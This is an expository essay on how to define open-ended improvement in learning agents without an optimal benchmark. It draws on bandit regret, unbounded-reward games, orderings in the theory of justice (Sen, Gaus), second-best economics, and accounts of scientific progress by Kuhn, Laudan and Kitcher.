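# Defining open-ended improvement in agents without reference to optimal performance

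## Why improvement is usually defined by distance from the best

Open-ended improvement continues without a final level. Most mathematical work on learning leaves little room for it, because an agent is measured by how far it falls short of the best possible performance. This practice comes from reinforcement learning, the part of artificial intelligence research that studies how a system can learn from rewards, and it works well when a best performance exists and the agent can reach it. In other cases, theorists need a different standard for calling one state of an agent better than another. People who argue about progress in science or ethics need one too, since nobody has a finished physics or a perfectly just society to compare the present with.

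### Agents, rewards and regret

*On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2023) defines an agent as a rule that gives the next action, possibly at random, based on the history, the record of all past actions and observations. An environment is a rule that gives the next observation, also possibly at random, based on the history and the latest action. Let H be the set of histories, A the set of actions, O the set of observations and Δ(X) the set of probability distributions over a set X. Then an agent is a function λ: H → Δ(A) and an environment is a function e: H × A → Δ(O). A reward function assigns a number to each step, and the performance v(λ, e) summarizes the rewards from a given point on as a single number. Two common choices are the average reward per step and the discounted sum, in which a reward i steps away is multiplied by γ^i, with γ below 1.

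Real agents have finite memory, so they cannot store a history of arbitrary length. Abel and colleagues therefore define a bounded agent as one with a finite number of internal states. After each step, an update rule computes the new state from the current state, the last action and the new observation. A policy, which is a fixed rule from states to actions, then selects the next action. The agent can still learn to act differently over time because its state includes its parameters and memory.

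The simplest example of these ideas is a bandit, a decision problem in which the agent repeatedly picks an action and sees a reward, and no action changes the situation. According to Lattimore and Szepesvári's *Bandit Algorithms*, the name goes back to the 1950s, when Frederick Mosteller and Robert Bush studied learning in mice and then had people play a slot machine with two arms. Suppose the left arm pays one dollar with probability 0.4, the right arm pays one dollar with probability 0.6, and each pays nothing otherwise. The agent has 100 pulls and does not know these probabilities.

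Regret is a comparison policy's expected reward minus the agent's. When the agent is compared with a set of policies, called the comparator class, regret is the largest such difference over the set. In a bandit, the natural comparator class is the set of policies that always pull the same arm. Lattimore and Szepesvári prove that regret against the best of these policies is a sum over the arms, in which each arm contributes the gap between its mean reward and the best mean, multiplied by the expected number of times the agent pulls it.

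Suppose an agent tries each arm ten times, then spends the other 80 pulls on whichever arm paid more, tossing a coin if they tie. It always pulls the left arm ten times in the trial, and in about 19% of cases it then chooses the left arm for the other 80 pulls too. On average this makes 10 + 0.186 × 80, or about 25, pulls of the left arm. Each earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 dollars less in expectation than a pull of the right arm, so the regret over 100 pulls is about 5 dollars. The agent earns about 55 dollars on average, compared with 60 for always pulling right.

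Theorists usually expect a good learner to have sublinear regret, meaning that its regret per pull shrinks towards zero as the number of pulls grows. The agent in the example fails this test because in 19% of runs it never goes back to the right arm, so its regret per pull settles near 0.037.

### Learning as a search that ends

The bandit is a small case of a general scheme. Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, write the standard problem as Λ* = arg max v(λ, e), which means finding the agents in a available set Λ whose performance no other agent in the set exceeds. Most research also assumes that the environment is a Markov decision process, in which the present state contains everything relevant to what happens next. In the standard treatment, such a process always has at least one optimal policy, and dynamic programming can compute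 it. Learning then becomes a search that ends when the agent finds that policy.

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists "learning as finding a solution" among the field's unexamined assumptions. Engineering practice matches this assumption. Developers typically train a policy and then freeze it, as *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026), a paper about learning systems in real use, observes. They did so with TD-Gammon, which learned backgammon by playing itself, and with AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Bowling and Elelimy, 2025) explains that the assumption is hard to give up because researchers' choices of goal, environment and test make one another look natural. Researchers who want a finished policy choose environments in which an optimal one exists, and they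 test on games that restart, where an optimal score makes sense.

A defender of the standard picture can object that it never required agents to reach the optimum. Sutton and Barto, in a textbook passage that Abel and colleagues quote, remark that trying to maximise a quantity does not mean the quantity is ever maximised; the agent is always trying to increase its reward. That is a fair account of what agents do, but it doesn't measure how well they do it, and Abel and colleagues leave open how to evaluate such agents or track their learning without an optimum. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, also treat learning as adaptation, and they look beyond reward altogether, to the search for novelty and to theories of the origin of life. Doing without an optimum does not require looking beyond reward, because an agent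 can have an ordinary reward and still have no best performance to aim at.

### Where the optimum fails

A bandit with infinitely many arms may have no best arm. If arm k pays 1 − 1/k on every pull, then arm 10 pays 0.9, arm 100 pays 0.99, and every arm pays less than the next. The supremum of these payments, their least upper bound, is 1, but no arm pays it. *Simple regret for infinitely many armed bandits* (2015) studies a random version, where the learner can at any time draw a new arm whose mean comes from a fixed distribution. The learner has to divide its pulls between trying new arms and working out which of the old ones is good. If the distribution is uniform between 0 and 1, the best of n arms has a mean of n/(n + 1) on average.

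This mild form of the problem can be fixed. Lattimore and Szepesvári assume throughout their book that a best arm exists, but they note that arguments using nearly optimal arms could replace this assumption. One can still compute regret against the supremum, 1, even though no policy attains it.

The repair fails when rewards have no upper bound. In *Exploration Unbound*, Arumugam, Xu and Van Roy (2024) describe a student who visits a geometry teacher every day and recites as many digits of π as she likes. The teacher pays her if every digit is right and fines her if any is wrong, and both amounts grow with the number of digits she recites. They then analyse a similar game with a hidden sequence of positive integers. With one choice of constants, a player who names the first k entries correctly earns 2^k, and a player who gets any of them wrong loses 2^(k−1). A player who knows three entries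 can earn 8 a day for ever, and learning a fourth would double that. Arumugam and colleagues prove that a player who ever stops exploring is not optimal, and neither is one who always explores. Daily reward has no maximum, so every player is infinitely far from the top, and that distance cannot distinguish a player who knows three entries from one who knows three hundred.

The authors show that, for any fixed number of days, this game still has an optimal policy, which mixes safe play and exploration at random, with a mixture that depends on the number of days. But the game has no final level. The general definitions of performance in the two 2023 papers above exclude such games because both require performance to lie between fixed limits.

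An optimum can also exist and be useless to the agent. Suppose a lamp flashes red a random number of times and then blue a random number of times, with no upper limit on either. The agent acts only at the end of the round, when it earns 1 for saying correctly whether the two numbers were equal. Counting the flashes and comparing the totals earns 1 every time, so an optimal rule exists, but no agent with finitely many states can follow it. If the agent has k states, at least two of the red runs of length 1 to k + 1 leave it in the same state. If the blue run then matches one of those two lengths, the agent gives the same answer, or has the same odds of each answer, after either red run, although the correct answers differ. Adding states makes the errors rarer but never removes them.

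The best policy can be as hard to recognise as to represent. If the two arms of the slot machine paid 0.6000 and 0.6001, an agent would need on the order of a hundred million pulls to tell them apart, so it could pull the better one for years without good evidence that it was better. Behdin and colleagues see both obstacles in many deployed reinforcement learning systems, where the agent may be unable to represent an optimal policy or may need more experience to learn one than the finite training phase provides. They appeal to the big world hypothesis, the claim that the world is far more complex than any agent in it can represent.

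The standard definition leaves the choice of the set Λ to the designer, who can take the maximum over only the agents that someone could build. But the benchmark then changes with the agent's size. Suppose extra memory raises an agent's performance from 0.90 to 0.93, while the best possible performance for an agent of its size rises from 0.92 to 0.97. The agent performs better, but its distance from the best has doubled from 0.02 to 0.04.

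The last problem arises when an agent is already optimal. Jonathan Schaeffer and his co-workers solved checkers in 2007, and Behdin and colleagues cite their program as a case where no amount of learning would improve the win rate. They regard this as a good reason to leave the program alone, and they are right for a closed game with one measure of success. The definition is less suitable when the available options can change. An agent that always pulls the 0.6 arm has zero regret because no available arm is better, so on that measure it can never improve. If the owner adds a third arm that yields 0.9, the agent's regret rises to 0.3 per pull, even though the agent hasn't changed.

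### Four choices

In the standard picture the optimum settles four matters at a stroke. Anyone who gives it up has to settle them separately.

An ordering ranks an agent's states, or outcomes, as better or worse. A single reward number ranks every pair, which, as Abel and colleagues point out, requires a definite preference, or indifference, between any two experiences, including a walk on the beach and a breakfast, or happiness and justice. An ordering doesn't need a best option. If arm k of a slot machine pays 1 − 1/k, for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, every arm pays less than the next. An ordering may also have gaps, so that some changes are neither better nor worse. Whether comparison makes sense without an ideal is disputed in political philosophy. The choice of ordering can determine how large an improvement appears. Behdin and colleagues report that Cursor Tab, a code-completion system that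 learns from whether programmers accept its suggestions, came to show 21% fewer suggestions with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both figures are relative changes on the same volume of requests, the number of accepted suggestions rose by about 1%, since 0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01. This is a large gain if versions are ranked by interruptions avoided, but almost no gain if they are ranked by accepted suggestions.

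Regret also depends on the baseline. For the same 100 pulls, the agent in the slot-machine example has a regret of 5 against always pulling right, −5 against alternating between the arms (which earns 50), and −15 against always pulling left. Arumugam and colleagues measure policies in the digit game against a reference policy that the analyst picks, since an optimal one may not exist. They subtract in the other order, so a positive number means the agent did better than the reference. The baseline could also be the agent's own past or, in what Bowling and Elelimy call deviation regret, systematic changes the agent could have made to its own choices.

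We must also decide how much weight to give the distant future. An average over an infinite run ignores any finite part of it, so an agent that wastes its first million pulls and then plays perfectly scores the same as one that plays perfectly from the start. Discounting favours early rewards. With γ at 0.9, a reward 50 steps away counts for about half of one per cent of its value. When rewards are unbounded, many policies may have infinite discounted sums, so Arumugam and colleagues instead use a criterion that compares running totals as the horizon grows.

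The least visible choice in the standard picture is who judges whether the agent has improved. The slot-machine agent cannot calculate its own regret, because the formula contains 0.6, the number it is trying to discover. The judgement comes from a theorist who knows the machine. Without such an outsider, it has to rest on the reward signal, a human assessor or the agent's own estimates, and each of these can be wrong. The most obvious source of error is luck. An agent that pulls the right arm 20 times and collects 15 dollars, then pulls it 20 more times and collects 9, has not become worse. Lattimore and Szepesvári suggest that regret is arguably a better measure of skill when it uses the true means of the chosen arms instead of the actual payments, but only someone who knows the means can compute that version.

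The four choices constrain one another. Bowling and Elelimy judge an agent in hindsight, using only the situations it actually met, so they don't need assumptions about the environment. But they acknowledge that their measure does not give a full ranking of agents, because two agents that act differently meet different situations.

### Improvement, change and speed

An agent can keep changing forever without getting better. Abel and colleagues define a continual learning agent relative to a basis, which is a chosen set of simpler agents. An agent is a continual learner if its behaviour amounts to switching among members of the basis and never settling on one. If the basis consists of "always pull the left arm" and "always pull the right arm", an agent that alternates between the two arms counts as a continual learner, but its hundredth pair of pulls earns no more on average than its first.

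The same continual change can be useful in a different environment. Abel and colleagues ran a learning algorithm in a grid world that switched among ten hidden versions, with a probability of 0.001 at each step, so that no fixed policy in the basis could be optimal. Over 250 runs, an agent that kept learning at a constant rate earned more reward on average than one whose learning rate shrank to zero. Even there, much of the continued learning went toward recovering performance lost after each switch. Their definition of continual reinforcement learning, the setting in which the best agents never stop learning, also relies on an optimum, but it applies "best" to agents that change their policies rather than to the policies themselves.

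Rewards can also rise without any change in the agent. If the owner of the slot machine raises the payout of both arms by 0.1, every agent earns more. To tell whether the agent itself has improved, we have to compare what its old and new behaviour would earn in the same circumstances, which again requires choosing a baseline.

How fast an agent improves doesn't determine whether its improvement has an end. Arumugam and colleagues compared two methods for learning the first two digits of π. Thompson sampling, which tries actions according to their probability of being the best, needed up to 90 attempts, while a variant that learned one digit at a time needed at most 20. The variant is much faster, but neither method has anything left to learn once it has both digits. An agent that keeps learning new digits may have no final level, even if each digit takes it a thousand times longer than the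 last.

"No final level" has a weak and a strong reading. The weak reading requires only that performance keep rising, so an agent whose performance at step t is 1 − 1/t qualifies, even though it can gain only 0.01 more after step 100. The strong reading requires that performance eventually exceed any given level, which is possible in the digit game but not in any environment with bounded rewards.

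## Ranking states as better or worse when there is no best one

An agent has improved when its present state is better than an earlier one. This compares two states, and it isn't obvious why the comparison would need to refer to a best state. Philosophers have debated this question mostly about societies, asking whether a theory of justice must describe a perfectly just society. Much of that debate is about the structure of the relation "better than", so it applies to agents as well.

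### What "better than" has to satisfy

The states being compared may be policies, versions of a program or ways of organising a society. The notation x ≽ y means that state x is at least as good as state y. If x ≽ y holds but y ≽ x does not, x is better than y. If both hold, x and y are equally good, and if neither holds, they are unranked. The relation is transitive if x ≽ y and y ≽ z together always imply x ≽ z. A transitive relation that ranks every pair is a complete order, and one that may leave some pairs unranked is a partial order.

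"The best state" can mean a greatest state, which is at least as good as every other state, or a maximal state, which no other state beats. In a complete order, every maximal state is also greatest. In a partial order, several states can be maximal simply because they aren't ranked against one another, and then none of them is greatest.

The whole numbers 1, 2, 3, ... ranked by size form a complete order with no top of either kind, because n + 1 is larger than n for every n. The payments 1 − 1/n of the slot machine with infinitely many arms have no top either. Adding a payment of 1 gives the set a greatest member, but 3/4 is still better than 2/3, as it was before.

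The sequences n and 1 − 1/n give the same ranking, since n is larger than m exactly when 1 − 1/n is larger than 1 − 1/m. We can't tell from a ranking alone whether an agent's performance is approaching a ceiling or growing without bound. The strong reading of "no final level", on which performance eventually passes any given mark, only makes sense if we can also say how much better one state is than another.

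Broome (1993), in *Goodness is reducible to betterness*, argues that anything one can say with "good" one can also say with "better than", so a person who knew which of every pair of alternatives was better would know all there is to know about goodness. He intends this reduction to hold whether betterness is cardinal, meaning that it makes sense to ask whether A is better than B by more than C is better than D, or only ordinal. He compares goodness with width. "The Mississippi is wide" means that it is wider than a typical river, but width does not fully reduce to "wider than", because saying that an electron has no width means more than that nothing is narrower. Broome looks for a similar zero of goodness and finds comparisons instead, as when "It is a good thing you remembered the corkscrew" means that forgetting it would have been worse.

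Broome's hardest case is a life that contains nothing good or bad, such as that of a person who is never conscious. Such a life looks like a natural zero, but Broome thinks it could still have been better if that life had never been lived. He therefore accepts that wellbeing has a natural zero but denies that goodness has one. His view of goodness suits agents well, because a "good" agent is one that beats some standard, and someone has to choose the standard. Adding 10 to the average reward of every agent would move the zero without changing any comparison between them.

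Broome's argument has a gap for our purpose, though, because he looks only for a zero of goodness. He accepts that some properties have a highest degree, since a calculation can be perfectly correct, but he assumes that if goodness had absolute degrees of any sort, it would have a zero. Answering someone who thinks we judge societies or agents by their distance from perfection takes a different argument.

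### Sen's case against starting from the ideal

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argues in *What Do We Want from a Theory of Justice?* (2006) that knowing the ideal is neither sufficient nor necessary for comparing two actual social arrangements. He is responding to John Rawls, who began his theory of justice by working out the principles of a perfectly just society. If a theory only divides societies into just and unjust, a country that abolishes slavery but keeps other injustices is unjust both before and after, so the theory can't count abolition as an improvement.

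Knowing the best state is not sufficient for ranking the others, because many rankings share the same top. A person who thinks the *Mona Lisa* is the best picture in the world has not told us whether she prefers a Gauguin to a Van Gogh. With ten pictures and no ties, 362,880 different rankings put the *Mona Lisa* first. Distance from the best does not settle the rest of the ranking, because a society can fall short in several ways, such as violating liberties or distributing goods unfairly, and a description of the perfect society does not include how to weigh these failings against each other. Sen (2009), in *The Idea of Justice*, adds that resemblance is a poor guide to value. A drinker whose favourite is red wine might rank white second and a blend of the two last, although the blend is more like red than white is.

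Sen also thinks we don't need to identify an ideal to compare two alternatives. We can compare the heights of Kanchenjunga and Mont Blanc without knowing that Everest is the highest mountain. He then considers a weaker claim, that a systematic method of comparing pairs must at least eventually identify a best option. This follows if, for example, the order is complete and transitive and the set is finite. An infinite set may have no best option, just as there is no largest whole number even though we can compare any two by size.

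Sen's example of three children and a flute illustrates an incomplete ranking. Anne is the only one who can play the flute, Bob has no other toys, and Carla made it. Sen thinks each child's claim rests on an impartial reason, and that there may be no non-arbitrary way to choose among them. Suppose three judges each favour a different child but agree that giving the flute to any child is better than breaking it. Their shared ranking puts all three outcomes above breaking the flute but does not order them. All three are therefore maximal and none is greatest, but the judges can still firmly advise against breaking the flute. Similarly, people can agree that famine in a rich world is unjust without settling whether a top tax rate of 45% is more just than one of 46%.

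Estlund (2016) grants in *Just and Juster* that an ordering from less just to more just would be enough for practical choice, without any line between just and unjust. He also mentions pursuing "expected justice", but an ordering alone isn't enough for that. To judge a reform with an even chance of a gain or a loss, we have to know how large each would be.

Some comparisons need an ideal. A piano tuner who wants a string to sound at 440 hertz counts 441 as better than 443, and could not rank the two without that target. The example of Everest shows that comparing heights doesn't need an ideal, but it cannot show the same for justice or skill. For each measure, we have to check whether the ranking depends on the ideal.

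The optimum often has no effect on how regret ranks two agents. On the two-armed slot machine, the agent that tried both arms first had a regret of about 5 dollars relative to always pulling the right arm, and the agent that alternated had a regret of 10. The difference of 5 is also the difference between their earnings, 55 and 50. In general, if v* is the best performance and v₁ and v₂ are the two agents' performances, then (v* − v₁) − (v* − v₂) = v₂ − v₁, so v* cancels and any other fixed number would give the same ranking. The optimum matters when the agents have different benchmarks. For example, a larger memory can raise the best performance an agent could achieve, and the better agent can then have the higher regret.

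### Fewer defects, less value

Economists have recognized the problem with judging by resemblance to the ideal since at least 1956, when Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published *The General Theory of Second Best*. An optimum usually requires several conditions to hold together. Lipsey and Lancaster proved that if one of them cannot be met, meeting the others is in general no longer the best policy.

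A polluting monopoly illustrates the mechanism. Suppose buyers will pay 12 − q dollars per tonne when q tonnes are on sale. Each tonne costs 2 dollars to make and causes 6 dollars of pollution damage. The total value to society is what buyers would be willing to pay in total minus both costs, or 4q − q²/2, which is highest at q = 4. The market has two defects. A single firm restricts output to keep the price up, and it pays nothing for the pollution. Competition would remove the first defect, and a tax of 6 dollars per tonne would remove the second.

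| Defects that remain | Output in tonnes | Total value in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Monopoly and untaxed pollution | 5 | 7.5 |
| Untaxed pollution only | 10 | −10 |
| Monopoly only | 2 | 6 |
| None | 4 | 8 |

The monopoly produces too little for its customers, but while pollution is untaxed, its low output is useful because it limits pollution. Breaking up the monopoly doubles output and turns a gain of 7.5 into a loss of 10. Taxing pollution but keeping the monopoly cuts output too far and lowers the gain to 6. Each reform makes the market worse, even though it leaves fewer defects and so brings the market closer to the ideal by that count.

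A defender of the ideal can reply that we should measure a state's distance from it by how far the state's total value falls short of 8, not by counting defects. This ranks the states correctly. But anyone who can compute those shortfalls already has the four totals and can rank the states directly, so again they don't need the ideal.

### When local gains lead away from better regions

The same market shows a weakness in relying on comparisons with nearby states. A government that made one reform at a time and refused any change that lowered total value would keep both defects forever, because removing both takes two reforms and the first would lower total value.

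A. John Simmons raised this kind of objection to Sen in *Ideal and Nonideal Theory* (2010). He accepted that we can tell which of two lower peaks is higher without knowing about the highest. But he held that this doesn't settle which one to climb, since one may lead towards the highest peak and the other away from it. Gerald Gaus turned this picture into a model in *The Tyranny of the Ideal*. As Gaus (2018) explains it, height stands for justice and sideways distance for how much a society's arrangements resemble those of the ideal. On a rugged landscape, a society may have to become less just for a while to get closer to the ideal. Here is a small landscape with invented heights.

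| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justice | 40 | 55 | 70 | 60 | 45 | 50 | 75 | 100 |

The ideal is at position 8. A society at position 4 has a height of 60, between heights of 70 at position 3 and 45 at position 5. If it takes the step that improves it, it moves to position 3, further from the ideal, and stops there because both neighbours are lower. To reach the ideal from there, it would have to pass through heights of 60, 45 and 50 before it was better off than at position 3. If each step takes ten years, it would take until the sixth decade for its total justice to catch up with that of a society that stayed at position 3.

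A review of the book for the Niskanen Center sums up Sen's approach as "just go up" and gives the objection that it can strand a society on such a minor peak. According to the review, Gaus takes the objection seriously but concludes that Sen is more right than wrong, because people know the arrangements close to their own fairly well and distant ones badly. *Introduction to Symposium on Gerald Gaus' The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2017) describes the resulting dilemma, which Gaus calls The Choice, between taking local improvements a society is fairly sure of and giving some of them up to pursue an ideal it may have misjudged. A more diverse society may see more of the landscape, but its members are likely to disagree about what they are looking for.

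Suppose the people at position 3 cannot turn back once they set off, and they think the far hill is 100 high with probability p and 50 high otherwise. The expected height at the end is 50 + 50p, which exceeds 70 only if p is above 0.4. The bad decades on the way raise the required probability further.

Simmons's objection is sound against a rule of movement, but it doesn't affect Sen's comparisons, since 70 is still more than 60. It also doesn't show that we need the ideal. The people at position 3 have a reason to cross the valley if they know that position 7 is at 75 and that they can stay there, even if they have never heard of position 8. If every hill had a higher one behind it, there would be no ideal, but stopping at the first hill could still be a mistake. The travellers need a way to compare the futures that each step makes possible. If there is always a higher hill, this comparison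 raises its own problem, because a traveller who always crosses one more valley may never enjoy any of the heights.

### Agents judged on many tasks

Every position in the landscape has a single height, but an agent usually has several scores, and these may rank agents differently. For example, two agents might be tested on three tasks, each scored from 0 to 1.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
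| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Agent B | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

With equal weights, A averages 0.60 and B about 0.63. If the first task counts for 60% and the others for 20% each, A has 0.72 and B has 0.62. As long as the second and third tasks have equal weights, A ranks above B only when the first task counts for more than 40%.

One agent Pareto-dominates another if it does at least as well on every task and better on at least one. An agent with scores of 0.95, 0.5 and 0.45 dominates A, and it gets the higher total whatever positive weights we choose. Dominance is thus the part of the ranking that all such weightings share, just as all the judges agree that the flute should not be broken. Dominance does not rank A against B, but partial agreement about the weights can settle some of these cases. For example, people who agree that the first task deserves at least half the weight, and that the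 other two deserve equal shares of the rest, can agree that A is better than B without agreeing on exact weights.

Dominance becomes rarer as the number of tasks grows. If two agents' scores on each task were independent draws from the same continuous distribution, one agent would dominate the other with probability 2^(1−n) on n tasks, which is one in four for three tasks and one in 512 for ten. Real agents that score well on one task tend to score well on others, so dominance is more common among them than this, but each additional task is another on which an otherwise better agent can lose.

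Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter took this to its limit in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015). An agent is Pareto optimal over a set of environments if no other agent dominates it there. Hutter had earlier proved that AIXI has this property over all computable environments, meaning roughly those that a computer program could simulate. AIXI is his theoretical agent that maximises expected reward across these environments, giving simpler ones more weight. Leike and Hutter showed that the property is no distinction, because every policy has it. (Their policies may use the whole history, so they are agents in the sense of Abel and colleagues.)

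If two agents never randomise and differ at all, neither can dominate the other. Some history leads both of them to a point where they choose different actions for the first time. A short program can run an environment that reproduces the observations and rewards of that history up to this point. The reward at every later step is then 1 if the action taken at this point was the first agent's choice, and 0 otherwise, so the first agent does better. In a second environment with those two rewards swapped, the second agent does better.

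So if "improved" means "at least as good in every computable environment and better in one", no change in an agent's behaviour is ever an improvement or a deterioration. The partial order ranks no agent above another, so every agent is Pareto optimal, including one that always pulls the left arm of the slot machine and one that has spent a lifetime learning.

We can restore comparisons by restricting the environments. If we consider only slot machines whose right arm pays more on average, always pulling right dominates always pulling left. We can also weight the environments, but then the ranking can depend heavily on the weights we choose. For any computable policy, Leike and Hutter construct weights that are legitimate in AIXI's theory and make AIXI follow that policy for as long as it expects the policy to keep earning more than some small amount of reward.

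### Improvements that lead back to the start

A developer who finds dominance too demanding might accept an update whenever it does better on most tasks. Suppose version 1 of a program scores 3, 2 and 1 on three tasks, version 2 scores 1, 3 and 2, and version 3 scores 2, 1 and 3. Version 2 beats version 1 on the second and third tasks, and version 3 beats version 2 on the first and third. But version 1 beats version 3 on the first and second, so after three approved updates the developer is running the original program again. The Marquis de Condorcet found this kind of cycle in majority voting in the eighteenth century, and it can also occur among players of a game, as in rock, paper, scissors.

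Ignoring small differences can have the same effect. A team might treat programs within one percentage point of accuracy as equally accurate and pick the faster one. It replaces a program that is 90% accurate and takes 30 seconds with one that is 89% accurate and takes 20, then replaces that with one that is 88% accurate and takes 10. The team then compares the latest program with the first and returns to the first because it is two points more accurate. Each decision looked reasonable, and the tolerance may have been sensible given the noise in the tests.

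Broome would deny that either rule expresses "better than", since he holds that every comparative of the form "more F than" is transitive as a matter of logic. Larry Temkin disputes this in *Rethinking the Good* (2012). He argues that the considerations relevant to comparing A with B may differ from those relevant to comparing A with C, so "better, all things considered" might not be transitive. This dispute matters little for measuring agents, because a program that has returned to its original code has not improved, even if each step along the way is called "better".

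Transitivity excludes cycles. If each state in a chain is better than the one before and the chain returns to its first state, transitivity makes that state better than itself, which is impossible. A practical test for cycles is whether we can give each state a number that does not depend on what we compare it with and that rises with every accepted change. If we can, no sequence of accepted changes can return to its start. Dominance passes this test because the sum of the scores rises with each step. The majority rule fails it, and in the example the sum stays at 6 throughout. When the states can be listed one by one, such a numbering exists for every rule that produces no cycles. The numbers don't need to have a maximum, so a rule can exclude cycles even when there is no optimal state.

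A fixed ranking without cycles limits how many times an agent of fixed size can improve. If the agent has N possible internal states and every change of state is an improvement, it can visit each state at most once, so it can improve at most N − 1 times. With ten bits of memory, that is 1,023 improvements. For a large neural network, the limit is too large to matter in practice, but endless improvement still requires either an agent that can grow or a ranking that changes. If the ranking changes, the agent can return to earlier states. In the switching grid world of Abel and colleagues, an agent can improve after every switch and still keep returning to behaviour it had learned before.

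## Progress measured from the starting point in science and ethics

Almost everyone agrees that physics is better now than it was in 1600. Philosophers explain such judgements in two ways. Progress-to means coming closer to a goal, while progress-from means improving on an earlier state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Progress* (2002) illustrates progress-to with a traveller to San Francisco, who measures her progress by the distance left to go. A pianist who wants to play ever better can compare her playing with last year's, without needing a perfect pianist as a standard.

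Every account of progress-from needs a "better than" relation between earlier and later states, because distance from the start doesn't distinguish improvement from decline. A pianist who injures her hand also moves away from where she began. The accounts differ mainly in where this relation comes from.

### Evolution from what we know

The best-known version comes from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (Kuhn, 1962) describes long periods of normal science, in which researchers use a shared paradigm (a body of theory, methods and model solutions) to solve puzzles. Occasionally, a revolution replaces the paradigm. Progress within normal science is easy to explain, because the paradigm determines what counts as a solution. Progress through revolutions is harder to explain, because the winners write the textbooks and would call any result progress.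 Kuhn admits that comparing this to the rewritten history in Orwell's *1984* is not altogether unfair.

Kuhn thinks scientists are reluctant to adopt a new paradigm unless it seems to solve a recognised problem that nothing else can solve and promises to keep a large part of its predecessors' problem-solving ability. A community that chooses paradigms this way will tend to solve more problems over time, and to solve them more precisely.

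Kuhn then argues that this growth needs no destination. He proposes replacing "evolution-toward-what-we-wish-to-know" with evolution from what science already knows. He models this on Darwin's account of natural selection, which produced the eye and the hand without a goal, whereas earlier evolutionists such as Lamarck and Spencer thought that evolution followed a plan. In Kuhn's view, conflict within the scientific community selects theories in much the same way as natural selection.

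The analogy with natural selection does not show that science improves, because selection favours whatever suits the current environment, and a long series of selected organisms need not improve on any fixed scale. Kuhn's 1969 postscript partly addresses this. Kuhn thinks an uncommitted observer could tell which of two theories on the same line of descent came later, if neither was too near its origin, by comparing the accuracy of their predictions, the number of different problems they solve, and their balance between specialised and everyday subject matter. He concludes that science develops in one direction and cannot reverse. A consistent direction alone would not make this progress, since the number of authors per paper might show which theory came later just as well. The criteria must also be worth satisfying, and Kuhn plainly thinks solving puzzles is worthwhile.

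Kuhn doesn't extend this account of progress to truth. He grants that Newton's mechanics is better than Aristotle's for solving puzzles, and Einstein's better than Newton's. But he finds no steady direction in these theories' accounts of what the world contains, and he thinks Einstein's general relativity is in some important respects closer to Aristotle's physics than either is to Newton's.

### Counting and weighing problems

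In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), Larry Laudan judges a theory by the number and importance of the empirical problems it solves. He counts two things against it. The first is its anomalies, which are problems that it fails to solve but a rival solves. The second is its conceptual problems, such as contradictions within the theory or conflicts with other well-supported beliefs. Science progresses when successive theories in a field do better on this overall measure. A solution doesn't have to be true. Ptolemy solved the problem of why planets sometimes seem to move backwards by using epicycles, which don't exist.

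Suppose an old theory solves ten ordinary problems, each with a weight of 1, and has one anomaly with weight w. Its balance is 10 − w. A new theory solves the anomaly and eight of the ten ordinary problems. The two it doesn't solve count as anomalies because the old theory solves them, and it also has a conceptual problem with a weight of 2. Its balance is 8 + w − 2 − 2, or 4 + w. The new theory is better if w is above 3 and worse if w is below 3.

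Laudan gave no numerical scale for w, but he said what should raise or lower it. A problem becomes more important when some theory in the field solves it, or when scientists come to see it as the model for many other cases. It becomes less important when they doubt that the phenomenon exists or hand it over to another field. An anomaly counts for more when the mismatch is large and has gone unsolved for a long time. Two scientists could accept all of these sensible considerations, and still one could set w above 3 and the other below it.

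Counting problems is no easier than weighing their importance. Why metals resemble one another could count as one problem or as 21, one for each pair of the seven metals known in antiquity. Laudan's measure gives a clear result when a theory gains a lot and loses little, but in close cases the result depends on how people divide up the problems.

### Pragmatic progress

In 1993, the philosopher Philip Kitcher defined scientific progress as the greater achievement of goals that all inquirers share or ought to share. By 2015 he had come to think this was a mistake, partly because he saw no way to work out overall progress when science advances towards some goals and retreats from others (Choi, 2026, *Progress in Science*).

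Kitcher now distinguishes teleological progress, which has a destination fixed in advance, from pragmatic progress, which means overcoming present problems and limitations. A pianist makes pragmatic progress when she smooths out her uneven trills. In science, the important problems are those that matter to particular groups of people in their circumstances. Kitcher applies the same idea to ethics, rewriting a famous line of Martin Luther King's as "The moral arc of the universe bends away from injustice" (quoted in Bakshi 2025, *On Scientific Progress*).

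Choi points out that this doesn't get rid of aims, since the pianist aims at even trills. Kitcher also says that each step has a local goal, though no goal guides the whole sequence. His view therefore makes clear what it means to call each step an improvement. It is less clear what it implies about a hundred steps together.

### Progress without an aim

Kabir Bakshi goes further and proposes an account of scientific progress that doesn't refer to any aim. He starts from methods and techniques, which scientists prize. Physicists use Feynman diagrams, for example, to simplify calculations about colliding particles. The Large Hadron Collider could not have detected the Higgs boson in 2012 without its more than ten thousand superconducting magnets. Bakshi argues that building these magnets added no knowledge, because engineers had long known how to make such magnets, but was still progress.

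Philosophers who define progress as an increase in truth, knowledge or understanding usually answer that developments such as Feynman diagrams promote progress without constituting it, just as an alarm clock promotes getting up early. Bakshi thinks this distinction is incoherent. If whatever promotes progress is progress, then a peace treaty is scientific progress because it frees money for research, and so is the defeat of Robert E. Lee's army at Appomattox because it helped to bring peace. If promoting progress is not enough, then neither the treaty nor Feynman diagrams count as progress.

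Alexander Bird, who holds that progress is the growth of knowledge, has tried to avoid this by counting only developments that are directly connected to the cognitive goal of science. This criterion includes X-ray crystallography and excludes a large grant. Bakshi replies that if "directly connected" means adding knowledge, the technique constitutes progress after all, and if it means anything weaker, the criterion does not help.

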